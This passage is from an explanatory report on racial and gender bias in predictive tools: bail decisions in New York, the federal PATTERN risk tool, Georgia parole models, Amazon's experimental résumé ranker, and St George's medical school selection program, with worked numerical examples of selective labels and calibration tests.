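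The analysis shows how much label bias would be enough to matter, but estimating the actual amount requires other evidence. These examples assume that the hidden offending is among white defendants. Drug surveys support that assumption, because white people report using and selling drugs at least as often as Black people, who are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The incident reports suggest the opposite for robbery and assault. Broward's label counts an arrest for any new crime, so an analyst would need to know the mix of offences and the chance of arrest for each before choosing a value of α or even deciding which group has more hidden recidivists.

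## New York City bail records and the outcomes they lack

Police records miss some of what released defendants do. Bail records also have selective labels, meaning they contain no outcome for defendants whom a judge kept in jail before trial. New York City's records are unusually useful for studying this problem because the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others.

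### How release decisions distort the record

Economists use "pretrial misconduct" to mean failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Suppose a court has 100 defendants in group A and 100 in group B. In each group, 60 people are steady, with a 10% chance of misconduct if released, and 40 are risky, with a 60% chance. The true misconduct rate if everyone were released is therefore 30% in both groups. Judges release everyone in group A but only 70 people in group B.

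| | Released | Misconduct among released | Recorded rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Group B, if judges jail 30 risky people | 70 | 12 | 17% | 30% |
| Group B, if judges jail 30 steady people | 70 | 27 | 39% | 30% |

Stricter treatment makes group B look safer than it is if judges are good at spotting risk in that group, and more dangerous than it is if they misjudge that risk. Recording the jailed defendants as "no misconduct" does not correct the error, because it gives group B a misconduct rate of 12% or 27%, both too low.

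A model can make accurate predictions despite the missing outcomes if judges decide only on information that is also in the file, because jailed defendants would then resemble released ones with the same recorded features. But judges also see things that nobody records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and 50 of them have relatives in the courtroom. If released, 10% of those 50 would miss court, compared with 50% of the others. If a judge releases only the defendants with relatives present, the records will show that 10% of released defendants with this file missed court. A model trained on those records would predict that only 10 of the 100 would miss court and recommend releasing them all, but 30 would miss court.

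### Comparing an algorithm with judges

The missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether an algorithm would decide better than a judge, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on released defendants in New York City and used differences between judges to get around the problem.

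Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The cases were assigned at random, so the two groups of defendants are alike. Among those released, 27 of the lenient judge's defendants commit misconduct, compared with 22 of the strict judge's. The strict judge's ten extra detentions therefore prevented about five cases. Suppose the algorithm instead starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. If eight of those ten committed misconduct, 19 cases remain among the 80 people still released, three fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison uses only recorded outcomes, so it can test whom the algorithm would jail among the people a lenient judge released, but not whom it would release among those the lenient judge jailed.

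In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The researchers use "crime" loosely to mean whatever bail judges are supposed to prevent, which under New York law is failure to appear. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violence or limiting racial inequality, in which case it could outperform them on a goal they were not pursuing. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

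Later work gives a more cautious estimate of judges' mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) note in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that predicting who will miss court is hard even for experienced judges. In a journal article covered by Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about misconduct risk, given what they know about defendants. Because this figure is a minimum, it does not show how many of the other judges predict well.

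### Estimating risk among people nobody released

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used New York records to study how differently judges treat white and Black defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. Their sample has 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. They left out cases that almost any judge would dismiss.

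Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Adjusting for court and time reduces the gap from 7.2 percentage points to 6.8. Neither figure measures discrimination, because the groups may differ in risk. Also adjusting for charge and criminal record lowers the gap to 5.2 points, but this can hide discrimination that works through those features. For example, a judge who gives too much weight to old drug arrests may disadvantage Black defendants without considering race. Arnold and colleagues therefore wanted to hold only misconduct risk fixed, so they needed each group's true misconduct rate, including the people in jail.

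Their method starts with how New York assigns cases to judges. The city rotates judges through day and night shifts in five courthouses, and defendants appear soon after arrest, so police and lawyers can hardly predict which judge will hear a case. Within the same courtroom, shift, weekday and month, lenient and strict judges should therefore see similar defendants.

The next step uses the differences in judges' leniency. Suppose judges who release 70% of Black defendants see misconduct in 24% of those they release, judges who release 80% see it in 27%, and judges who release 90% see it in 30%. The rate rises because more lenient judges release riskier people. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone, and so has no missing outcomes, gives a rate of 33%. No New York judge releases everyone, but several come fairly close.

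Arnold and colleagues drew this line separately for each race and tried three shapes. A straight line gave true misconduct rates of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants. A quadratic curve gave 31.9% and 39.4%. Their preferred method, a local regression that gives more weight to the judges closest to releasing everyone, gave 34.6% and 43.6%. The recorded rates among released defendants were about 27% and 33%, so the records understated the risk in both groups and the difference between them.

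With the true rates, the analyst can work out how often judges release people of each type. The table shows this calculation using the study's overall averages, before any adjustment for court and time.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released, misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Estimated true misconduct rate | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among people who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% |
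| Release rate among people who would | 59% | 53% |

For example, 65.4% of white defendants would not commit misconduct if released, and judges released 86% of that group (56.3% of all white defendants). The racial gap in release rates is about 4 points among people who would not commit misconduct and 6 points among people who would. Arnold and colleagues average the two gaps, weighting them by each group's share of all defendants (61% and 39%), which gives 4.7 points here.

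After adjusting for court and time, they attribute 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap in release rates, or 62%, to discrimination and the rest to differences in risk. This is their most conservative estimate; the share is 79% with either the straight line or the quadratic curve. By the conservative estimate, 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants. Newly appointed judges and lenient judges discriminated less. Judges with a large gap in the earlier half of their cases also tended to have one in the later half.

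These estimates could guide policy. In a simulation, setting race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory judges cut average discrimination by 36%, and quotas for all judges almost eliminated it. Quotas based on the raw gaps produced slight discrimination against white defendants, because those gaps include differences in risk as well as discrimination.

### Assumptions and objections

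The result requires that judges are assigned at random. A joint test found no significant relationship between defendants' characteristics and their judge's leniency, though in some versions the result for Black defendants only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.101). The result also requires that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. If a strict judge's manner made released defendants more careful to return, for instance, the line would be wrong. Arnold and colleagues call this assumption untestable but reasonable, since bail judges make a single decision and misconduct follows soon after.

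Many studies that use judges' leniency need the stronger assumption that every stricter judge would also jail anyone a lenient judge jails. This method does not, so it allows judges to disagree about who is risky.

The extrapolation is harder to defend, because it makes a claim about people whom even lenient judges jailed. To check it, Arnold and colleagues predicted misconduct from recorded features and extrapolated those predictions in the same way. They had the features for jailed defendants too, so they could compare the results with the known average predictions for all defendants. The results were close. The confidence interval included the average for Black defendants and narrowly missed the one for white defendants. The check is useful, but it does not cover risk missing from the file, which is the source of the difficulty with selective labels.

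A better way to answer the objection is to bound the misconduct rates. The share of white defendants who would commit misconduct if released is 20.4% if none of those jailed would have done so, and 43.7% if all of them would have. For Black defendants, the limits are 23.1% and 53.6%. If the white rate is 34.6%, as estimated, the Black rate would have to be 51.6% for there to be no discrimination. About 93% of jailed Black defendants would then have to be people who would commit misconduct if released, whereas the preferred estimate implies 67%. Bounds based on judges who release 90% of defendants put discrimination between 4 and 7 percentage points, and those based on a release rate of 80% put it between 2 and 9.

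The study may also define misconduct differently from what judges are trying to prevent. The results are similar when misconduct means only failure to appear or only a new arrest, but the gap rises to 6.8 points when it means only an arrest for a violent crime. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants, the study overstates their risk and so understates discrimination. Failure to appear depends less on the police, so the similar result for that outcome is reassuring.

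Some economists disagree about how to define discrimination. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy proposed measuring racial bias by comparing white and Black defendants who have the same non-racial characteristics and whom a judge is only just willing to release. Arnold and colleagues respond that this approach may suit the legal question of disparate treatment, which concerns intent. Their own measure follows the US doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it has unjustified effects on a protected group, whatever the intent. They add that a racial gap on their measure would probably be necessary evidence in a disparate impact case, but perhaps not sufficient.

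The choice matters because a judge with no prejudice could still have a gap by Arnold and colleagues' measure. The measure compares error rates, as ProPublica did in Broward County, and it conflicts with calibration in the same way because the two groups' estimated misconduct rates differ by 9 points. A judge who estimates risk accurately and jails everyone above a fixed level will tend to jail a larger share of the Black defendants who would have behaved well. Arnold and colleagues count this as statistical discrimination and argue that the law forbids judges to discriminate even when race helps predict risk. Using a further model, the study found evidence of both statistical discrimination and racial bias, so the 62% should not be read as the share caused by prejudice. Discrimination in policing, housing or jobs may also have contributed to the other 38% by creating the difference in risk.

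### The same test for an algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the method to a model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used. They trained it on released defendants, using features of the charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set its threshold so it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share judges released.

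Evaluating an algorithm takes one more estimate than evaluating a judge. Everyone a judge releases has a recorded outcome, but the algorithm recommends release for some people who stayed in jail. The researchers therefore also estimated the share of all defendants of each race who would both be recommended for release and commit misconduct if released. They measured this share among the people each judge released and, as before, extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The estimates were 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants.

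The algorithm recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Among equally risky defendants, the gap was 7.9 points, about three-quarters of the total. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial risk tool, had a gap of 6.7 points. Both models had these gaps even though race was left out of the data.

At this threshold, the 7.9 points come mainly from the algorithm releasing more white than Black defendants who would commit misconduct, and much less from it detaining more Black defendants who would not. The published figures imply that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among those who would not, the rates are about 85% and 83%, and Arnold and colleagues found a significant difference in this group only when the algorithm released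 fewer people overall.

At the same overall release rate, the algorithm's gap is larger than the judges' 4.2 points. This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who showed that an algorithm can reduce crime or jailing along with racial disparities but did not show that every accurate algorithm will.

Selective labels mattered less here than they could have. The algorithm's gap was 1.2 points lower when measured only among released defendants, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. An auditor could not have known this in advance, and the result may not hold in a court with stricter judges or a different algorithm.

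In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the method to change the algorithm. They trace the gap to inputs that differ systematically by race among people with the same true outcome. Suppose Black defendants who would return to court have on average one more prior arrest than white defendants who would return. A model that counts arrests will rate them as riskier even though both groups would return. The economists estimate such differences using the variation in judges' leniency and remove them from the inputs. On the New York data, this eliminated the measured discrimination and made the predictions more accurate.

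### What judges do with a score

All these simulations treat the algorithm's output as the final decision, but in a real court a judge receives a recommendation and can ignore it. New York's judges already received recommendations during the study period, based on a six-item checklist developed by a local non-profit.

Judges may respond differently to the same information depending on the defendant. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases that gave a defendant's offence, criminal history and social background. Some judges also received an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. For affluent defendants, the estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4%. For relatively poor defendants, it raised the probability from 45.8% to 61.2%. Affluent defendants were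 therefore about 14 percentage points more likely than poor ones to be incarcerated without the estimate, and about 17 points less likely with it.

The experiment varied wealth, not race, and the cases were hypothetical, so it shows only that a score can have opposite effects on two groups. If judges responded to race in a similar way, a tool could pass every test on its data and scores and still widen the racial gap in jailing. Suppose a tool gives 100 white and 100 Black defendants the same moderate score and recommends releasing all of them, and the same share of each group would miss court. If judges release 80 of the white defendants but only 60 of the Black defendants, the 20-point gap arises after the tool has produced its scores. To find that gap, an auditor would need court records that list each defendant's race, the score the judge saw and the judge's decision.

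## PATTERN, the risk tool of the US federal prisons

US law requires the Department of Justice to test PATTERN every year and publish the results. Outsiders can therefore see the tool's full points table and how its scores turned out for each racial group. The COMPAS formula, by contrast, is secret.

The Department of Justice built PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) under the First Step Act of 2018, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons has scored people serving federal sentences with it since January 2020. The Act lets eligible prisoners earn credits towards an earlier move to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. They earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments in a row. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the Bureau applies their credits. According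 to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a 2026 report by Congress's audit office, prisoners can earn credits without taking part in a programme.

### How the score works

PATTERN has four scales, which predict general and violent recidivism separately for men and women. General recidivism means any arrest (except for minor traffic offences) or return to federal custody within three years of release. Violent recidivism means an arrest for a violent act in the same period.

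The scales use 15 items, which do not include race. On the men's general scale, age adds up to 35 points and criminal history up to 40. Past violence, escapes and reports of misconduct in prison add smaller amounts, while education, drug treatment and completed programmes subtract points. For example, a man of 28 gets 28 points for his age. If he also has a moderate criminal history (16 points), a high school diploma (−2) and no drug problem (−6), and no other item applies, he scores 36, which is within the low-risk range that ends at 39. The same man with an untreated drug problem would score 42, which is medium risk. Each prisoner's final risk level is the higher of his or her levels on the general and violent scales.

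The current weights come from the records of 150,592 people who left federal prison between the 2009 and 2013 fiscal years. The developers used boosted regression, which builds a model in many small steps, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and then converted the coefficients into whole-number points. Selective labels are less of a problem here than with bail, because everyone in the file had left prison and so had an outcome. But the file omits people who were about to be deported, and it can't include anyone who never left prison.

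### The latest revalidation

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women released in fiscal year 2019. They left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the researchers calculated their scores from old records. The table gives each scale's AUC for ranking people with recorded recidivism above people without it.

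| | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| White | 0.799 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.707 |
| Black | 0.753 | 0.744 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| Hispanic | 0.768 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Asian | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.860 | 0.716 |
| Native American | 0.734 | 0.708 | 0.732 | 0.626 |

PATTERN ranks Black and Native American men less accurately than white men. Some of the women's figures rest on very little data. Only one of the 96 Asian women was arrested for violence, so the 0.716 for Asian women reflects only how her score compared with those of the other 95.

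An AUC calculated within one group also can't show whether the whole group's scores are too high. If the Bureau added 10 points to every Black man's score, the order of their scores would stay the same, and so would the AUC for Black men.

### Testing for over-prediction

To find errors of that kind, the researchers compare people of different races who have the same score. They fit a logistic regression for each scale:

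log-odds of recidivism = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × (1 if the person is Black, 0 if white)

The full version has a similar term for each of the other groups. If *c* is zero, Black and white people with the same score have the same chance of recidivism. If *c* is negative, Black people have a lower chance of recidivism than white people with the same score, so the tool over-predicts their risk relative to white people's.

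On the men's general scale, the odds of recorded recidivism for Black men were 0.71 times the odds for white men with the same score. At a score where half of white men had recorded recidivism, about 42% of Black men would have it. The researchers average these differences over everyone in the sample to get a result in percentage points.

| Recidivism compared with white people at the same score | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
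|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The general scales over-predict risk for Black and Hispanic people and under-predict it for Native Americans. For Black men, the direction depends on the label, since the violence scale under-predicts their risk. These errors are relative because a PATTERN score doesn't stand for a stated probability. One could equally say that the general scale under-predicts risk for white men compared with Black men.

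The published counts make the differences easier to picture. They give these rates of general recidivism for men at each level:

| | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 32% | 63% | 80% |
| Black | 7% | 30% | 55% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 31% | 58% | 76% |
| Native American | 12% | 56% | 78% | 87% |

Native American men rated low risk had about the same rate as Black men rated medium risk, but only prisoners rated low risk can earn the extra credits.

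Pooling the levels can hide over-prediction. Black men had less recidivism than white men at both the minimum and the low level, but slightly more when the two levels are combined (28% compared with 26%). This is because a fifth of all white men were at minimum risk, compared with 4% of Black men. The test avoids the problem by holding the exact score fixed.

If medium and high ratings count as flags, PATTERN's false positive rate was 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. Its predictive value was lower for Black men, at 66% against 72%. In Broward County, COMPAS had a similar gap in false positive rates but a slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants. PATTERN would therefore appear biased against Black men by the measures of both sides in the COMPAS dispute.

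The general scale put slightly fewer white women than Black women at medium or high risk (20% against 21%), although white women had more general recidivism (34% against 27%). Black women were more likely to have misconduct reports and a history of violence, and to lack a high school diploma, all of which raise the score. Prison staff write the misconduct reports, so that item may partly measure how closely they watch different prisoners.

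The over-prediction for Black men has also grown. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found no significant difference on the general scale for men released in 2014 and 2015, then a difference of about 2% for 2016 and 3% for 2017. Changes in arrest patterns may explain some of the trend, but they can't fully explain why the tool over-predicts risk for Black women, because it already did so in its training data.

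### Recorded arrests as the truth

The test can only compare scores with recorded outcomes. Suppose that 48% of Black men and 48% of white men with a score of 40 have a new arrest. If police arrest 80% of the Black men who reoffend but only 60% of the white men who do, then 60% of the Black men and 80% of the white men with that score actually reoffend. The tool overstates Black men's risk relative to white men's by 20 points, but the test does not detect this because the arrest rates are equal.

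Label bias could make PATTERN's true differences larger than the measured ones. General recidivism includes drug arrests, which overstate Black people's share of drug offending, so the general scale may over-predict by more than 6.6 points for Black men. Arrests for robbery and assault often understate Black people's share of those offenses, in which case the violence scale would under-predict by more than 4.9 points. Nobody has measured either effect among people leaving federal prison.

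The National Institute of Justice accepts that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a group difference in the data is genuine. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues in its *PATTERN Public Comment* that the Department of Justice can't settle whether the tool is fair until it deals with the errors in the tool, its definition of recidivism and its inputs.

One proposal is to train PATTERN on new convictions instead of arrests. The Bureau announced work on this with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, but in 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to know whether the data would be usable. Using convictions would exclude arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but it would also add any bias in the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

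### Scoring errors

In 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to check PATTERN. They began with the developers' data and code and found so many mistakes that the Institute postponed the first revalidation. Its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists the mistakes. The published tables gave the wrong points for three items, and one cut point was wrong. The developers had used people's age at release, although staff score their age at assessment. They had also counted programmes that prisoners joined as programmes they completed, and every day of work in the prison industries as a separate work programme.

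The reviewers corrected the data and retrained the model, which changed 37 of the 60 weights. They applied both versions to everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020. About 11% of men and 10% of women got a different risk level, and 5,130 men and 348 women crossed the line between low and medium risk. The tool's overall accuracy hardly changed, so the AUC alone would not have revealed the problem.

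Staff also made mistakes when they scored prisoners by hand. The Bureau compared their ratings with a computer program's and found that the two gave different risk levels for more than 20% of prisoners. It automated the scoring in 2021.

### How cut points change the disparity

The corrected weights, version 1.3, did not much change the racial differences in prediction. New cut points did change the racial make-up of the risk levels. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) announced the new cut points for the general scales, set partly to reduce racial disparities. WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released from prison* reported the Department's estimate that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might now qualify as minimum or low risk. The Department did not change the violence scales, so the new cut points could not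 help anyone whom those scales put at medium or high risk.

The table shows how much the results for the 2019 releases depend on the cut point. It uses the men's general scores from their last assessment before release and changes only which risk levels count as favourable.

| Levels counted as favourable | White men | Black men | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20% | 4% | 0.20 |
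| Minimum and low (the actual rule) | 62% | 41% | 0.66 |
| Minimum, low and medium | 81% | 70% | 0.86 |

The ratio ranges from 0.20 to 0.86 for the same men with the same scores. It also depends on the date of the assessment. At their first assessment, 54% of white men and 27% of Black men would have been at minimum or low risk, a ratio of 0.49. Prisoners earn credits throughout their sentences, so the ratio at either date is incomplete.

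Moving a cut point can't correct over-prediction, because the scores stay the same. A Black man and a white man with 42 points still have different chances of recidivism, whichever risk category the Bureau assigns to that score.

### PATTERN today

The Bureau still uses version 1.3, which it introduced in May 2022. Its May 2026 policy, *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives*, requires staff to recalculate each prisoner's risk at regular reviews. GAO examined 57,902 people who entered prison between June 2022 and March 2024 and found that about 75% got their first risk assessment within the required 28 days. Late assessments can delay when prisoners start earning credits at the higher rate.

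As of January 2026, the August 2024 revalidation was the latest. Results for the next group due for study, people released in fiscal year 2020, will be harder to interpret. Some of them may have left prison early because of their PATTERN scores, and the pandemic affected both releases and policing.

### The Georgia parole data

The Institute also published a dataset on people released on parole in Georgia so that researchers could build their own models. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) used it to test whether racial gaps in such models could be due to chance.

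Joshi tested four types of model: logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis (another method that weights and adds features), and random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. Joshi split the records into 250 parts, trained each type of model on 249 of them and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until every part had been used for testing. This gave 250 results for white people and 250 for Black people on each measure, and a t-test compared the two averages.

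| White rate minus Black rate, in percentage points | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: predicted not to reoffend | 2.3 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| People who did not reoffend: predicted not to | 4.2 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| People who reoffended: predicted not to | −0.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| People predicted not to reoffend: did not | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
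| People predicted to reoffend: did | −0.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

All four models cleared white people more often, including among those who did not reoffend, and Joshi counts both gaps as bias against Black people. But the fourth row shows that white people whom a model cleared were less likely to reoffend than Black people it cleared. Joshi reads this as unfairness to white people, since they had to be safer to be cleared. On the third and fifth rows, the results for logistic regression conflict with those for the other three models.

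Joshi also tested calibration by sorting people into ten bands of predicted risk and comparing the outcomes of white and Black people within each band. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis both failed this test. It is the most similar of the tests to the one for PATTERN, but it doesn't show the direction of the difference or its size in percentage points.

Statistical significance adds little here. The tests are so sensitive that Joshi treats the gap of 0.1 points for logistic regression as "reverse discrimination", although it amounts to one in every thousand people who reoffended. Any two of the 250 versions of a model also share more than 99% of their training data, so the tests don't measure how much the gaps would vary with a different set of parolees.

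The sizes of the gaps are more useful, and no model has the smallest gap on every measure. Logistic regression has the smallest gap in who gets cleared but the largest in how often a clearance proves correct. It is also the least accurate model, at 66% compared with 74% for gradient boosting.

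## Amazon's résumé ranker and other systems trained on past selections

PATTERN's label is meant to record what people did after leaving prison, but the label in a hiring tool often records what the employer decided. The tool then copies any prejudice behind those decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reviews evidence that recruiters treat groups differently. On one recruitment platform, people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer contact messages than other citizens.

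### Amazon's experimental ranker

The best-known tool of this kind was an experiment at Amazon. The company published no data or audit, so the public account rests on a Reuters article by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, whose sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project.

Starting in 2014, Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

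By 2015, Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software development and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants had, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

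Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. They also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Accounts differ on whether Amazon used the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

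Retellings often go further than the Reuters article. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* describes the tool as being in regular use and gives bias as the only reason for dropping it. Goodman's ACLU commentary, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, assumes that the models compared applicants with Amazon's existing engineers. The Reuters article doesn't say this. It describes the résumés but not the label, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the models learned from hiring decisions, current staff or something else.

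The label matters because a male majority among the résumés would not be enough to produce the penalty. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the firm hires 5% of each. Applicants with "women's" on their résumés then have the same 5% chance as everyone else, and a model has no reason to mark the word down. A penalty arises if women's share is lower among the people with the favourable label than among those without it. This could happen because managers rejected good women, because the women who applied had weaker qualifications, or because the team compared the résumés of a mostly male staff with those of a more mixed group. (If few résumés contain the word, chance could also produce a penalty.)

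### St George's Hospital Medical School

An older British case is better documented. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) describe it in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview, hoping to save work and make the choices more consistent. Franglen studied how staff selected applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Training now does this kind of adjustment automatically. By 1982, the program was making all the initial selections.

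The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to a minister's answer in Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988), the Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and the school accepted the allegations as proven. The school later offered places to three applicants it had turned down. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that most colleagues responded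 with ostracism.

Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected bias already in the system. The high correlation doesn't prove this. Sixty applicants are 3% of 2,000, so a program could wrongly reject all 60 and still agree with an unprejudiced panel about the other 97%. The way Franglen built the program is better evidence for their conclusion. If staff had selected on academic merit alone, surnames and birthplaces would have done little to help a program reproduce their decisions.

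The bias was also not apparent from the make-up of the student body. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of applicants with such names, so the Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the form.

Human selection had similar problems elsewhere. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the country's 28 medical schools in 1990. After accounting for qualifications and some other predictors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names. A model trained on these schools' decisions could have learned the same pattern.

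### Deleting names and pronouns

An employer might try to prevent this by removing names and other signs of sex before training. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested that remedy on 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which stated the occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. They trained each type of model once on biographies with first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr", and once on biographies without them.

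With the gendered words left in, the simplest model recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the model recognised. An employer who used it to find surgeons would therefore start with a pool that was more male than the profession.

This happened even though the labels were people's stated occupations, not a prejudiced manager's choices. Suppose a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, and the data contains equal numbers of both. If 15% of the surgeons and 50% of the physicians are women, a man with that biography has a 63% chance of being a surgeon, and a woman has a 23% chance. A model trained for accuracy will use that difference and label every woman with such a biography a physician, including those who are surgeons.

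Deleting the names and gendered words made the gaps smaller and hardly affected accuracy. The remaining gaps still tended to favour whichever sex was more common in the occupation. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and their advantage in recognition fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74, depending on the type of model.

The remaining text still carried information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier could identify the person's gender 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother". After the deletions, the neural network relied more heavily on "women" to predict occupation, which is close to what Amazon's team reportedly found. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would be infeasible.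 Some of the difference may come from men and women specialising in different areas of the same occupation, in which case a stricter filter would also remove some information relevant to the job.

Newer text models can extract much more, as Isley and colleagues found with their admissions applications.

### Job performance as the label

Another option is to train on how well people did the job. This avoids copying the hiring decision, but managers usually supply the new label too.

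*"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large retail chain. Each year, supervisors rated their past performance and future potential, each on a scale from 1 to 3. The table gives approximate shares, with the women's ratings calculated from the published differences between the sexes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Highest performance rating | 23% | 25% |
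| Lowest performance rating | 7% | 6% |
| Highest potential rating | 5% | 4% |
| Lowest potential rating | 60% | 67% |
| Promoted each year | 12.6% | 11.0% |

A tool trained on this firm's performance ratings would learn to score women slightly higher than men, while one trained on its potential ratings or promotions would learn to score them lower. Differences in potential ratings account for about half of the gender gap in promotions, according to the 2025 summary that accompanies Benson, Li and Shue's *Data and Code for: "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*.

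The lower potential ratings underestimated women. Women went on to get higher performance ratings than men who had received the same performance and potential ratings the year before, and they were less likely to leave the firm. Their supervisors still gave them lower potential ratings the following year. This comparison assumes that the performance ratings don't favour women. Women also outperformed men on sales figures, which were available for some of the staff, and this supports the assumption.

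Although biased, the potential ratings helped predict future performance, even among people with the same current performance rating. Benson and colleagues calculated that promoting people without considering potential ratings or gender would nearly close the promotion gap but lower the average future performance of those promoted. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve predicted performance, though supervisors might respond by rating women lower.

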